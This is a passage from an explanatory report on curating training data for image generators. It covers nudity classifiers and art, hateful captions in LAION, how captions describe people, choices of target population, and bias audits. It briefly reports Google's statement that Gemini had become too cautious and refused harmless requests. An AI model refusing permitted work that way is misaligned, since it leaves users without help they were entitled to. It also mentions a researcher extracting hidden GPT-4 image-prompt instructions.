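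The raw data also contributes to the gap between groups. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) cites a Bloomberg News finding that 20% of the captions for "Latina" in Stable Diffusion's training data contained explicit terms. A better classifier would therefore narrow the gap but not close it.

The best evidence on art comes from *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024). It tested three classifiers on 143 contemporary artworks that social media platforms had censored, 3,173 nudes from WikiArt and 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit. The table shows the share each classifier flagged.

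| Pictures | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censored contemporary art | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| WikiArt nudes | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| Pornography | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

Replacing OpenNSFW2 with NudeNet would keep many more artworks in the training data and catch slightly more pornography, so on this evidence people on both sides should prefer it. Choosing between NudeNet and Private Detector is harder. Private Detector flags the least art, but only because it is more permissive about nudity in general, and it misses more than a quarter of the pornography.

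NudeNet and Private Detector wrongly flagged female nudes more often than male ones, while OpenNSFW2 wrongly flagged both at about the same rate. All three classifiers flagged the same 81 WikiArt pictures. Of these, 93% showed at least one woman, at least partly because the collection has about four times as many female nudes as male ones.

Riccio and colleagues assumed that every artistic nude is safe, which some people would dispute. They also cite a dictionary that defines pornography as intended to arouse rather than to please aesthetically. But a maker's intention isn't always visible in a picture, and some artists blur the difference on purpose. Classification improved when Riccio and colleagues used a model that handles text as well as images. Dataset curators could try something similar, because a caption that names a painter or a museum can often identify an image as art when the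 image alone doesn't make that clear.

Better information won't settle every case. OpenAI's system card for DALL·E 3 lists nudity in a medical context among the harmful outputs that violated the company's policy. A nurse who wants to illustrate a leaflet on breast examination might reasonably object, but OpenAI could reply that a model that can draw a realistic breast for the leaflet can also help someone make a fake nude of a colleague. Nobody has measured how much a small number of medical or artistic nudes adds to a model's capacity for abuse. The steep start of the curve in *No Safe Dose* is a reason for caution, though its unsafe pictures weren't chosen to represent medicine or art.

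Less is known about the other contested subjects. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) points out that communities differ on what is inappropriate and that NSFW classifiers may flag some identities and bodies more than others. The classifiers could plausibly flag pictures of two men kissing more often than pictures of a man and a woman kissing, but the audits by Leu et al. and Riccio et al. didn't compare such pictures. Neither audit reported results for breastfeeding.

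The evidence from *No Safe Dose* tends to support a narrower filter for war photography. LlavaGuard's unsafe categories include violence and disasters, so a developer who followed them could lose pictures of bombed streets and field hospitals. In the *No Safe Dose* experiment, removing flagged pictures hardly reduced violent outputs. A historian could reasonably say that the filter removes a record of real events while making the model very little safer. But the experiment used mostly synthetic pictures, and a developer might still exclude photographs of the dead out of respect for their families.

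### Hateful text beside harmless pictures

A filter that examines only pictures misses harmful content in the accompanying text. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, ran a hate-speech classifier on the texts of 12.8 million image-text pairs from the English part of LAION-5B. About 6% of the texts were probably hateful among pairs whose pictures had an NSFW score of at least 0.5, compared with 0.24% among the rest. If the sample is representative, removing the higher-scoring pairs would still leave more than 5 million such texts in the English part of the dataset. Some of the remaining texts described sexual violence against women but were paired with inoffensive pictures. A model trained on such pairs can learn the association even though every picture has passed the filter.

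The English part of LAION-5B also had a higher rate of hateful text (0.34%) than the smaller LAION-400M (0.30%). Birhane and colleagues suggest that LAION may have drawn on worse parts of the web as it expanded, and that LAION-5B's looser CLIP cut-off may have contributed.

Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering text and pictures together, but warn that careless filtering can erase marginalised languages, identities and experiences. They cite research showing that hate-speech classifiers are themselves biased, labelling tweets in African American English as abusive more often than other tweets. Their own classifier gave a hatefulness score of 0.90 to a headline claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants while tax rises destroyed American jobs. Many people would call that headline partisan or misleading rather than hateful, and a developer who used the score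 as a cut-off would remove one side of a political argument.

Recaptioning avoids some of this, but then another model has to decide how to describe the people in the picture.

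## Describing people in labels and captions

A model that captions training pictures might describe the same photograph as "a dentist", "a female dentist" or "a Black woman in a white coat". All three captions can be accurate, but an image generator learns what words mean from them, so the wording affects what users can ask for and what they get when they leave details out.

### Why leaving something out also matters

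Suppose 1,000 training photographs show someone working at a desk, and 100 of those people use a wheelchair. If every caption is "a person at a desk", the generator should draw a wheelchair user about one time in ten when given that prompt. But it can't learn the word "wheelchair" from these captions, so they don't help it draw a wheelchair on request.

Now suppose the captions mention a wheelchair whenever there is one. Users can then ask for a wheelchair, but the 900 pictures still captioned "a person at a desk" all show people without one. A generator that matched these captions exactly would never draw a wheelchair user unless asked, although the pictures haven't changed. A compromise would be to mention the wheelchair in the captions of only half of the 100 pictures that show one. The caption "a person at a desk" would then cover 950 pictures, 50 of them of wheelchair users, so that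 prompt would produce a wheelchair user about 5% of the time.

Linguists call a category unmarked when people treat it as the normal case and don't name it. For example, people rarely write that someone in a picture isn't using a wheelchair. Being white is often unmarked too. In the podcast *Look at This Photograph*, the speaker recalls someone who objected to an image description that called a man white, asking, "Why do you have to mention his race?" If captions mention race only for people who aren't white, a generator trained on them will tend to show a white person when the prompt just says "person".

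This effect is weaker in real models, because a picture captioned "a wheelchair user at a desk" also has some influence on what the model draws for "a person at a desk".

### One photograph, four captions

Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021), in *It's Complicated*, discuss a photograph of a person called Leila walking down a street with a cane. They suggest that the best description depends on the audience and on what the describer knows about Leila. The captions in this table are based on their suggestions.

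| Caption | What a model could learn from it |
|---|---|
| "Leila walks down a street" | Almost nothing about the name from one picture, but Leila's face if many pictures carry the name |
| "A person walks down a street" | That a "person" may have dark skin and use a cane |
| "A person with darker skin and a short mohawk walks down a street with a cane" | What mohawks and canes look like, so that users can ask for them |
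| "A Black, disabled, non-binary person walks down a street with a cane" | To connect each identity word with whatever the pictures that carry it have in common |

The last caption uses the words Leila prefers, but it carries the greatest risk of teaching a stereotype. Non-binary people have no fixed appearance, but the network can only connect the word with what the picture shows. If most pictures captioned "non-binary" show people with short or dyed hair, the generator will draw non-binary people that way. Leaving the word out avoids this, but then users can't ask for pictures of non-binary people.

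### ImageNet's categories of people

Researchers found a similar problem in the full version of ImageNet, which dates from 2009 and has 14 million pictures. Its makers took 21,841 nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and searched the web for pictures of each. They then paid online workers to check that the pictures matched. The nouns included 2,832 for kinds of people. Few researchers looked at these, because most used a smaller version of ImageNet with 1,000 categories, only three of which were kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

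*Excavating AI* (Crawford and Paglen, 2019) drew public attention to ImageNet's labels for people. Its examples included a child in sunglasses labelled a "failure, loser" and a woman in a bikini labelled a "slattern". Other labels weren't insulting but described things that a person's appearance doesn't show, such as whether someone was an assistant professor or an associate professor, which were separate categories.

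Crawford and Paglen argue that naming a category treats it as something real, and that labelling pictures with it assumes that its members share a visible essence. They conclude that training data has no neutral or apolitical starting point, and that deleting offensive words or balancing the groups shown does not easily solve the problem.

Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), some of whom had helped make ImageNet, tried to clean up its categories of people in *Towards Fairer Datasets*. Twelve graduate students from four countries first flagged categories that were offensive, such as slurs, or sensitive, meaning that they could offend if applied wrongly, such as "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist". They judged 1,593 of the 2,832 categories unsafe and the other 1,239 safe for the time being.

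Online workers then rated the remaining categories from 1 to 5 by how easily the word brought an image to mind. Only 158, about 6% of the original categories, averaged 4 or more. "Gymnast" and "basketball player" passed, while "vegetarian" and "epidemiologist" did not. Yang and colleagues recommended training only on the 158, which would leave 133,697 of about 1.18 million pictures.

This rating is an imperfect measure of whether a category is visible. "Daughter" got a perfect 5, perhaps because many raters could picture their own daughters, but a stranger can't tell from a photograph that someone is a daughter. Unfamiliar words also got low ratings. "Cotter", a peasant in the Scottish Highlands, scored 1.7, while "peasant" scored 3.4.

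Image datasets collect pictures even for categories that aren't visible, because search engines return the most distinctive results. Yang and colleagues give the example of "Bahamian". Most Bahamians don't look different from other people, so a search tends to return people in traditional costume. Similarly, ImageNet's pictures for "mother" mostly show women holding children.

A model can learn to recognise such a category accurately without learning anything true about the people in it. When Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on 143 of the safe categories, it correctly identified 89% of the pictures labelled "ancient" (a person who lived in ancient times). Many of these pictures showed old artefacts, which are easy to tell apart from photographs of people.

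In a reply quoted by The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen welcomed the removal of pictures as a first step but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would resolve the deeper problems. Yang and colleagues themselves asked whether even "bridegroom" brings in too many cultural assumptions. Crawford and Paglen are right that the clean-up didn't produce a neutral list, since twelve students had to decide what was sensitive. But a list can get better without becoming neutral. Hardly anyone would defend labelling a child a loser, whereas people could reasonably disagree about removing "Zen Buddhist".

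The case for removing sensitive words is also weaker for image generators than for classifiers trained on ImageNet. Labeling a stranger an orphan makes a claim about a real person, whereas a generator needs to have learned the word to illustrate a novel about an orphan. But the generator still has to give the orphan some appearance, which may be a stereotype.

### Naming, not naming and asking

People who write alt-text for blind readers have argued about the same choices. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) compares the policies of two American museums with Facebook's automatic alt-text, a program that lists what it detects in users' photographs.

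To build its list of terms, Facebook asked 30 annotators to tag the most prominent things in photographs from a random selection of 200,000. It took the 200 most common tags and removed 103 that it considered disputed, hard to define visually or hard for a program to learn. The company left out words for gender because it thought photographs couldn't reliably show a person's gender. It also dropped "young" but kept "baby", "beard" and "jewelry". The program uses a term only if its confidence reaches a threshold, which is at least about 80% and as high as 98% for sensitive terms.

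Cooper Hewitt, a design museum in New York, starts from the rule that describers should share whatever they can see with people who can't. It asks them to include skin tone, age and visible disability, and to include gender if the person clearly performs it or the describer can verify it. Chicago's Museum of Contemporary Art allows describers to mention gender only if it is both evident and verifiable.

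The main argument for naming race, gender and disability is equal access. Sighted people use clues about them to understand a conversation or find others like themselves. Bennett and colleagues interviewed 25 blind and visually impaired people who were also people of colour, non-binary or transgender, and 19 of them said this information was very important when identity was the topic. Some also described themselves to correct an assumption that people are white, nondisabled and not transgender unless someone says otherwise.

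One argument against naming people's race or gender is that describers get it wrong. Thirteen of the 25 participants, including nine of the 11 who were non-binary or transgender, said that others' mistakes about their race or gender had seriously hurt them. Some participants also worried that always mentioning race overemphasizes it, because the description puts race first even when a sighted viewer would notice something else. Others feared that people from minorities would feel pressure to reveal more than they wanted.

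Better technology would reduce mistakes but wouldn't settle what a description should mention. Hanley and colleagues point out that a program can recognise wheelchairs reliably and that people largely agree on what a wheelchair is. Whether to mention one still depends on the picture and the reader. Leaving out context can also make an accurate description useless, as when Facebook's program described a photograph of President Kennedy's car just before the assassination as "Ten people, car".

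Describing only appearance is a popular compromise. When a describer can't check someone's identity, 24 of the 25 participants preferred details such as skin tone, hair and clothing to identity labels. These details let readers draw their own conclusions, as sighted people do. But one participant asked what "medium skin tone" means to someone who has never seen colour. Hanley and colleagues add that a short list of details can mislead, because readers may give too much weight to "red nail polish" if the only other word is "person". They also argue that what people consider visible depends on their society. For example, people who all have similar skin may not need words for skin tone.

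Asking the person avoids many mistakes. All the participants wanted to be described in the words they used for themselves, and 24 thought that AI descriptions would be ethical only if people controlled how they were described. But asking is difficult when there are many pictures. The Chicago museum had about 2,500 works, while Facebook users uploaded some 350 million pictures a day. Facebook could use face recognition to find what people had written about themselves, but then people would have to accept face recognition to avoid being misdescribed.

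The participants disagreed about whether companies should let AI describe people's race, gender and disabilities. Six were in favour, nine wanted companies to wait until they had dealt with bias, and ten doubted that it was appropriate. The first author recruited the participants through personal connections, mainly with leaders of activist groups, so the numbers don't show what blind people in general think.

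These arguments apply differently to training captions. No blind reader depends on them, and the people in the pictures will probably never see them, so a single wrong word does less direct harm. But a captioning model repeats the same word choices across billions of pictures, and those choices affect the images that everyone later generates. Microsoft describes a 2020 study in which blind and partly sighted people wanted different details depending on where they came across an image. A training caption can't be tailored to the reader's situation in this way, because it has to serve every prompt that someone might later write.

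A developer can hardly ask everyone in a billion web pictures how they want to be described, but could ask members of a group which words to use and which details to leave out. Their answers could help the captioning model avoid words that most of the group dislikes, though they wouldn't tell the developer how a particular person identifies.

### Who writes the captions now

OpenAI made large-scale recaptioning well known in 2023. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues blamed noisy and inaccurate captions for image generators' tendency to ignore parts of a prompt, so they built their own captioning model for DALL·E 3. According to *DALLE 3 Explained* (2023), they tuned it to describe subjects, surroundings, positions, visible text, style and colour.

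The Decoder reports that before training DALL·E 3, OpenAI trained three test models: one on human captions, one on short machine captions and one on detailed machine captions. According to *DALLE 3* (whatsai, 2023), the final training set had 95% machine captions and 5% original ones.

*Paper Summary #12* (2024), a blog post on OpenAI's method, explains that a very high share of machine captions gave the best results but made the generator dependent on long, detailed descriptions. Most users write short prompts, so OpenAI had its language model GPT-4 expand them, much as Baidu's enhancer does. GPT-4 therefore influenced how people were depicted, for instance if it added an age, a sex and a hairstyle to "a dentist".

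More recent developers publish more about their captioning methods but little about how their captioners should describe people. Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* describes a captioner that emphasizes text inside the picture, such as the words on a poster. For the final tuning data, a larger model rewrites each caption in several ways, from a few keywords to a detailed request. Baidu says this reduces biases from captioning models, but it seems to mean the difference between machine captions and the way users write. Shortening "an elderly Korean woman selling fish at a market" to "woman selling fish" would also imply that her age and nationality matter less than her sex. The report's account of captioning gives no rule for such cases.

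*i1* (2026), an open recipe for building image generators, also uses an Alibaba Qwen model to write captions. Its developers crop pictures before captioning them so that the captions don't describe things the crop removed. In tests on ImageNet pictures, results were better when each picture had five captions instead of one. With several captions per picture, a developer could mention a wheelchair in some and leave it out of others, as in the desk example.

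Captioning instructions can easily omit how to describe people. In *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025) asked their captioning model for a description of "the objects and scene" that could serve as a prompt, within a set number of words. The instruction doesn't mention people, so the captioning model's defaults determined when a person was described as "a woman".

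### The same pictures with different captions

Brack and colleagues used this instruction in an experiment that varied only the captions. They trained copies of an early version of Stable Diffusion on the same million pictures in the same order. One copy used the original web captions, and others used machine captions of various lengths and styles. To measure the effect, they generated 100 pictures for each of 150 occupations and had a classifier sort the faces by gender. The table shows averages over the occupations.

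| | Male share |
|---|---|
| People in the training pictures | 68% |
| Gendered words in the web captions | 41% |
| Gendered words in the detailed machine captions | 68% |
| Generated people before the extra training | 52% |
| Generated people after training on web captions | 62% |
| Generated people after training on detailed machine captions | 70% |

With the same pictures, changing the captions changed the proportion of men the generator drew by eight percentage points. The machine captions matched the pictures, and the generator trained on them drew men in nearly the same proportion as the pictures did. Brack and colleagues count this as an advantage of careful captioning, but it also means that accurate captions made the generator draw more men, because the pictures mostly showed men.

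The web captions fit the idea that men are the default, whose gender doesn't need stating. If the averages held for 100 photographs, 68 of men and 32 of women, the captions would use gendered words about three times as often for a woman as for a man. This figure is rough because web captions are often wrong or unrelated to the picture.

The generator trained on web captions drew fewer men than the one trained on machine captions. It should have drawn the most men if all that mattered was who appeared in pictures captioned only "an engineer", since those would mostly show men. Brack and colleagues suggest that it drew fewer because web captions refer to men less often. The vague captions may also have taught the generator less about occupations, so it stayed closer to its starting point of 52%.

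The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the machine captions were also longer and more accurate. Deleting only the gendered words from the machine captions would isolate their effect. Some results also don't obviously follow from the training data. Men made up less than 30% of the psychologists in the training pictures, but about 80% of those in the generated pictures. Brack and colleagues suspect that the data contained too few psychologists to have much influence.

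Describing everything in every picture also has a drawback. The generator trained on long captions followed prompts better, but it filled the gaps in short prompts with what Brack and colleagues call "the most generic choices", such as plain grey backgrounds. They measured this for whole pictures, not for people in particular, but it is a reason not to address the problem of unmarked groups by describing everyone in full. A generator rarely trained on the bare word "person" might draw the same typical person again and again.

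Captions of random lengths largely solved the problem, giving more varied pictures without making the generator worse at following prompts. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) had also found that mixing short and long captions worked best. Brack and colleagues gave a small, old model a short period of extra training, so the size of these effects may differ in current systems.

### What machine captions lose

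Recaptioning often removes information that isn't visible in the picture. *Stretching Each Dollar* (2024), which describes a cheap way to train an image generator, prints some web captions next to their replacements. "Blood Donor Cats" became a description of a cat with white whiskers looking up. The new caption is more useful for teaching a model to draw cats, but it leaves out why someone took the picture. This loss isn't inevitable, since another replacement kept the make and year of a 1929 Ford.

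Names of people and cultures can disappear in the same way. One picture in Brack and colleagues' training set came with a headline about delayed film releases, which hardly described the picture but did mention Disney's *Mulan*, a film about a legendary Chinese heroine. Three models captioned the picture, and none of the captions mentioned Mulan or China. One model wrote that the woman held a "Japanese katana" and another that she held a "tae kwon do sword", which suggests Korea. The most capable model described a fierce warrior woman in a red robe, which is accurate but could apply to many countries.

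A single picture can't show how often this happens, and newer captioning models may well recognise Mulan. But it does show two kinds of failure. Naming the wrong country trains the generator on false information, while a vague description adds nothing false but makes the picture no help to a user who later asks for a Chinese heroine.

Developers have a technical reason to prefer vague captions to inaccurate ones. *Precision or Recall?* (2024) compared generators trained on captions from three models. The captions from one model, BLIP, contained about a third as much information as those from another, uform, but were more accurate. The generator trained on BLIP's captions was better at combining objects and attributes as requested.

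For pictures of people, though, leaving out uncertain details can make a category more stereotyped. Suppose a captioner writes "woman" only when it is very confident, and "person" otherwise. It will probably be more confident about women with long hair and dresses than about women in hard hats and overalls. The generator would then learn the word "woman" mainly from pictures of conventionally feminine women, even if every caption were correct. Lowering the captioner's confidence threshold would label more of the other women as "woman", but it would also misgender more people.

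Using the original web text as evidence could avoid part of this choice. If a museum's page identifies the person in a portrait, the captioner doesn't have to guess. A developer could instruct it to keep such details when the page seems reliable. The Qwen team kept some web text for a similar reason. But web text also contains the insults and sexual descriptions that developers hope to remove, so someone has to decide which sources to trust.

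Brack and colleagues tried a different way to get more than one view of a picture, asking their captioning model to write as 20 characters, including a child and a historian who would explain cultural context. The captions were more varied, but the generator trained on them was much worse at following prompts. The experiment didn't test captions by people from different cultures. A developer who added such captions would still have to decide how much of each group's writing to include.

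## Which population the images should represent

Developers of image models influence how often each group of people appears, and critics often ask them for "representative" pictures. A set of pictures is representative of a population if each group makes up the same share of both, so the request is incomplete until someone names the population. A target distribution is the mix of people that a developer wants the training data or the outputs to match.

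### Four targets for "a CEO"

Suppose users type only "a CEO" and the generator makes 100 pictures. The developer could aim for the proportion of women found in unfiltered web images, the proportion in official statistics for some place and date, equal numbers of women and men, or whatever the user specifies.

*Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) cites US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures showing that 31% of the country's chief executives in 2023 were women. Data USA's *Chief executives & legislators* gives 29.6% for a slightly wider category in 2024. Across managers of every kind, the Bureau found that women held 8.8 million of 20.9 million jobs in 2023, or 42%. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) lists CEO among the occupations that lean male in Stable Diffusion's training data, which comes from the web.

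| Target | Women in 100 pictures of "a CEO" |
|---|---|
| The web as found | Fewer than 50 |
| US chief executives and legislators, 2024 | 30 |
| US chief executives, 2023 | 31 |
| All US managers, 2023 | 42 |
| All US workers, 2023 | 47 |
| Equal shares for men and women | 50 |
| What the user specifies | No answer, because the user didn't say |

One option is to match the mix of people in images on the web. This preserves a record of what people chose to publish, and seems to spare the developer from deciding who should appear. OpenAI took this target when it reweighted DALL·E 2's filtered data to match the unfiltered data. But who appears in web images depends on whom agencies, newspapers and shops photograph, and nobody designed the collection to represent a population of people. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label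 nearly 200 million people in that dataset, and classed about 42% as men and 35% as women. These figures describe web images after LAION had applied a CLIP filter, which may have raised the share of men, as a similar filter did in Hong and colleagues' test.

Official statistics describe real people, and anyone can check a model against them. A pupil who saw 100 pictures of CEOs that matched them would learn something true about American companies. The main objection is that a true proportion may result from unfair treatment, and repeating it in millions of pictures may help preserve it. Also, even if a model matches the statistics overall, many users will see less variety than the overall figures suggest. If a service returns four pictures per prompt and each has a 31% chance of showing a woman, the chance that all four show men is 0.69⁴, or about 23%. If men and women were equally likely,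 it would be about 6%.

The right statistic can also be hard to find. For 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity* gives no percentages for small occupations such as astronomers and physicists. It puts women at 50.5% of judges and other judicial workers, whereas Gupta and Brown quote 34% of judges for 2023. The difference is probably due more to a small sample or a different category than to two years of appointments. No agency counts the people who fit prompts such as "a friendly neighbour" or "a villain".

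Supporters of equal shares can reply that a picture of an imaginary CEO isn't a statement about real ones. They can add that the user left the person's sex open, so there is no reason to favour either, and that women shouldn't have to type an extra word to see someone like themselves. But a viewer may still conclude from the pictures that boardrooms are already balanced.

Equal shares also depend on the choice of categories. Girrbach and colleagues use seven racial and ethnic categories: White, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern, South Asian, East Asian and Southeast Asian. If each gets an equal share, the last three together make up 43% of the CEOs in the images. If the developer merges those three into one "Asian" category, leaving five categories, the Asian share falls to 20%. By comparison, Bureau of Labor Statistics counts for 2025 imply that 79% of people in US management, business and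 financial jobs were White, 10% Black and 8% Asian.

The remaining option is to leave the choice to users, who know what their pictures are for. A firm illustrating its annual report may need a picture of a woman in her sixties, whatever the national average is. This works well for detailed prompts but doesn't settle what the model should draw when the prompt is only "a CEO". It also requires training data with enough varied pictures of each group for the model to draw its members well on request, even if they are rare in the population.

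OpenAI has moved between these targets, according to *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026). In July 2022 it said that DALL·E 2 would reflect the diversity of the world's population when a prompt about people did not specify race or gender. For CEOs, that would mean about as many women as men, although few companies have that balance at the top. In December 2023 the researcher Derek Leben extracted instructions telling GPT-4 to assign ancestries with "EQUAL probability" when it described people for the image generator. The rule was gone a month later. By March 2025, OpenAI wanted a broader range of people than the most common demographics and said that the system should follow users' explicit preferences.

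People who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about the target. They might choose 31 to inform viewers about the present, or 50 to make it as easy for girls as for boys to imagine themselves in charge. Leaving the data alone is also a choice, because the model will then learn whatever proportions the crawl and the filters produced.

### How closely outputs follow the data

The choice of target population for the training data matters only if the data affects the outputs. *Stable Bias*, by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023), was one of the first large audits and covered about 150 occupations in Stable Diffusion and other generators. According to Gupta and Brown, it found that men and white people dominated the images. This kind of audit shows what a model produces, but not whether the skew came from the data or the training process.

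Seshadri and colleagues compared the two directly for Stable Diffusion, whose training data was public. They chose 62 occupations and generated 500 pictures for each with each of four prompts, such as "a photo of the face of an engineer". They then sampled training pictures whose captions named the same occupation. Software classified the faces as male or female. For each occupation they calculated

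amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures. In their example, women make up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of the generated ones. The amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points, so the model seems to have made the imbalance much worse.

The amplification averaged 12.6 points across the occupations. This is puzzling, because training rewards a model for matching its data. The captions explain much of the amplification. The prompts never mentioned gender, but more than half of the training captions did, especially when the person's gender was unusual for the job. Captions identified 68% of female mechanics as women but only 30% of male mechanics as men. Among the engineers whose captions gave no gender, only 10% were women, the same share as in the model's images.

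Seshadri and colleagues then made the comparison fairer in several ways.

| Training captions and prompts compared | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.6 |
| Only captions that don't mention gender | 8.7 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.8 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.4 |
| The training captions themselves used as prompts | 0.7 |

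The last figure understates the amplification, because a prompt containing "female mechanic" nearly always produces an image of a woman. Among training captions that didn't mention gender, the amplification was 2.1 points. Some of the gap therefore remains unexplained. Associations the text encoder already had may account for part of it.

The result clears the training process of most of the blame, but it doesn't help a user who types "an engineer" and gets nine men out of ten. It also means that a developer can hit a target in the pictures and miss it in the outputs. Suppose women make up a share p of the CEO pictures and the developer wants a share q. Each picture of a woman then needs the weight

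w = q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))

relative to a picture of a man. If p is 0.2, reaching 31% requires a weight of about 1.8, and reaching 50% requires a weight of 4. Now suppose the developer reaches 31%, so that 1,000 weighted pictures include 310 women and 690 men, and the captions mention gender as often as they did for mechanics. That leaves 99 women and 483 men with captions that don't mention it. A model that matched those captions would draw women only 17% of the time when asked for "a CEO". The developer would have to set the target for the unmarked captions, or change the captions too.

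Girrbach and colleagues tested the link between data and outputs across thousands of social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the LAION-400M captions that contained it and calculated what share of the pictures showed women, leaving out pictures that showed both sexes. They then used two early versions of Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of each category about 100 times. The share of women in the data correlated with the share in the generated pictures at 0.80. A straight-line fit explained about 64% of the variation between categories. In the main tests on CLIP models, the figure was 57% to 71%. They summarise these results as the data explaining 60–70% of the models' gender bias.

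The percentage describes how well the data predicts which categories lean more female than others, but it doesn't measure the overall skew. If a model drew exactly ten points fewer women than the data in every category, a line fitted to the results would explain 100% of the variation, and the model would still be ten points off. The correlation also doesn't prove that the data caused the model's skew. These versions of Stable Diffusion learned from parts of LAION-5B, which Girrbach and colleagues expected to resemble LAION-400M. Still, a relationship this strong over so many categories would be surprising if the data had little influence, and it fits Seshadri and colleagues' finding. The results for race were inconclusive because too few categories had enough images of people who weren't white.

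A target for the number of people in each group also does not determine how they are portrayed. Girrbach and colleagues searched LAION-400M's captions for 63 words related to crime. People classed as Middle Eastern had about three times their usual share in the matching pictures, and people classed as Black about one and a half times theirs. A developer could double the weight of every picture of a Middle Eastern person without changing the group's association with crime. Bowler (2026), in *Working To Solve AI's Disability Bias*, writes that image generators also rely on a narrow set of stereotypes about disabled people, and reports an initiative by the prosthetics maker Ottobock, Microsoft and the model-sharing company Hugging Face to make generated pictures of them more accurate.

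### What recent audits found

Gupta and Brown compared four generations of Stable Diffusion, released between 2022 and 2024, on 20 occupations. Half of these employ mostly men in the United States, and nearly all the others employ mostly women. Pictures that matched the official figures would therefore have shown women about half the time, but women appeared in less than a quarter of the 8,000 pictures. Women make up 48% of American scientists in the broad category that Gupta and Brown used, but between 1% and 18% of the scientists that the models drew. The skew didn't shrink steadily, since SDXL, the third generation, drew the most men (81%) and its successor, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, drew the fewest (70%). The software that classified the faces agreed with a human on 48 of 50 pictures. This check was small, but it suggests that classification errors are unlikely to explain the gap.

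*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared images from five models, including Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, with German employment statistics, using English and German prompts for 151 occupations. By that standard, the models didn't exaggerate the differences between men's and women's jobs. Most of them drew a smaller share of men in technical work than the share in the German statistics.

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium therefore looks biased in one audit and roughly faithful in the other. The choice of country may explain part of this difference, but Klassert and colleagues also used different software to classify faces and compared broad sectors, whose averages can hide errors in single occupations. Some of their German prompts used feminine job titles, such as "Buchhalterin" for a female accountant, which may have raised the share of women if the sector averages included those images.

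The language of the prompt affected the race of the people depicted more than their gender. When Klassert and colleagues switched from English to German, the share of faces classed as white rose in four of the five models, including from 68% to 97% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. In *Navigating Cultural Chasms*, Ventura, Ben-David and colleagues similarly treat a prompt's language as carrying culture, which can change what a model draws for a word like "city". Language is a weak clue to a user's country, since an English prompt may come from Nigeria or Britain, and German speakers aren't all white. This weakens the defence a developer might give for some of these shifts, that the model is guessing what the user wants.

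Klassert and colleagues found that DALL·E 3 drew men and women about equally often and was the only model that drew fewer than half of its faces as white in both languages. These results may owe little to its training data, because OpenAI had GPT-4 rewrite the prompts and at one time told it to apply the equal-probability rule.

The defaults of more recent commercial models match none of the population targets. In January 2026, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with four prompts that named no sex, race, age or job, and collected 1,600 pictures from each model.

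| Prompt (each followed by "photorealistic") | Women, Google's model | Women, OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |

The software classed 96% of the people in the images as white, and hardly any were children or old. The racial labels are uncertain, since Google's model drew noticeably darker skin than OpenAI's but the software classed nearly everyone from both as white. The figures for women are harder to explain by the choice of population. Google's model produced 94% women overall, a higher share than in any country, and the share of women changed when the prompt said "someone" instead of "a human being", although both phrases describe the same population.

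Assessing these defaults therefore doesn't require defending one target population over another. They look more like accidents than the result of anyone's view of whom the images should represent, though outsiders can't tell whether they came from the training data, later tuning or rewritten prompts.

### Diversity and historical accuracy

The best known dispute over a target population concerned Google's Gemini in February 2024. Users who asked it for historical figures posted pictures that included Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people and explained the failure on 23 February. According to Popular AI, Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Google also said the model had become too cautious and had refused harmless requests, and called the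 results "embarrassing and wrong".

By this account, the fault lay in tuning, not in the selection of training images, so the episode is weak evidence about dataset curation, though people often cite it in arguments about the values of image generators. It does show that a developer who applies one target to every prompt can produce inaccurate images. A varied group may be a reasonable answer to "soldiers", but "German soldiers in 1943" refers to a particular population, and almost everyone who wants diversity in the first case would want accuracy in the second.

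Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured this conflict in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They tested DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2, but couldn't test Gemini because Google had stopped it from generating pictures of people. Each of their 756 test cases names a historical event and a group of participants. GPT-4o proposed the events and used Wikipedia to label which races or sexes took part. Two people checked 130 of the labels and judged about 93% of them correct.

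The models drew each group of people with and without a request for diversity, such as adding "from diverse racial groups" to the prompt. Software then sorted the faces into seven racial categories, and one of the scores counted how many of the seven the picture correctly included or left out. If everyone at an event was white, a picture of only white people scores 7 out of 7. Adding one Black and one East Asian person lowers the score to 5 out of 7, or 71%.

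Asking for diversity lowered DALL·E 3's average on this score from 65% to about 57%. Stable Diffusion's fell from 64% to between 59% and 61%, depending on the wording. Wan and colleagues put the average loss in accuracy at 11% and call it a "factuality tax". Their results for gender are less reliable because, under one wording, the two models have identical figures on all four measures, which suggests a copying error.

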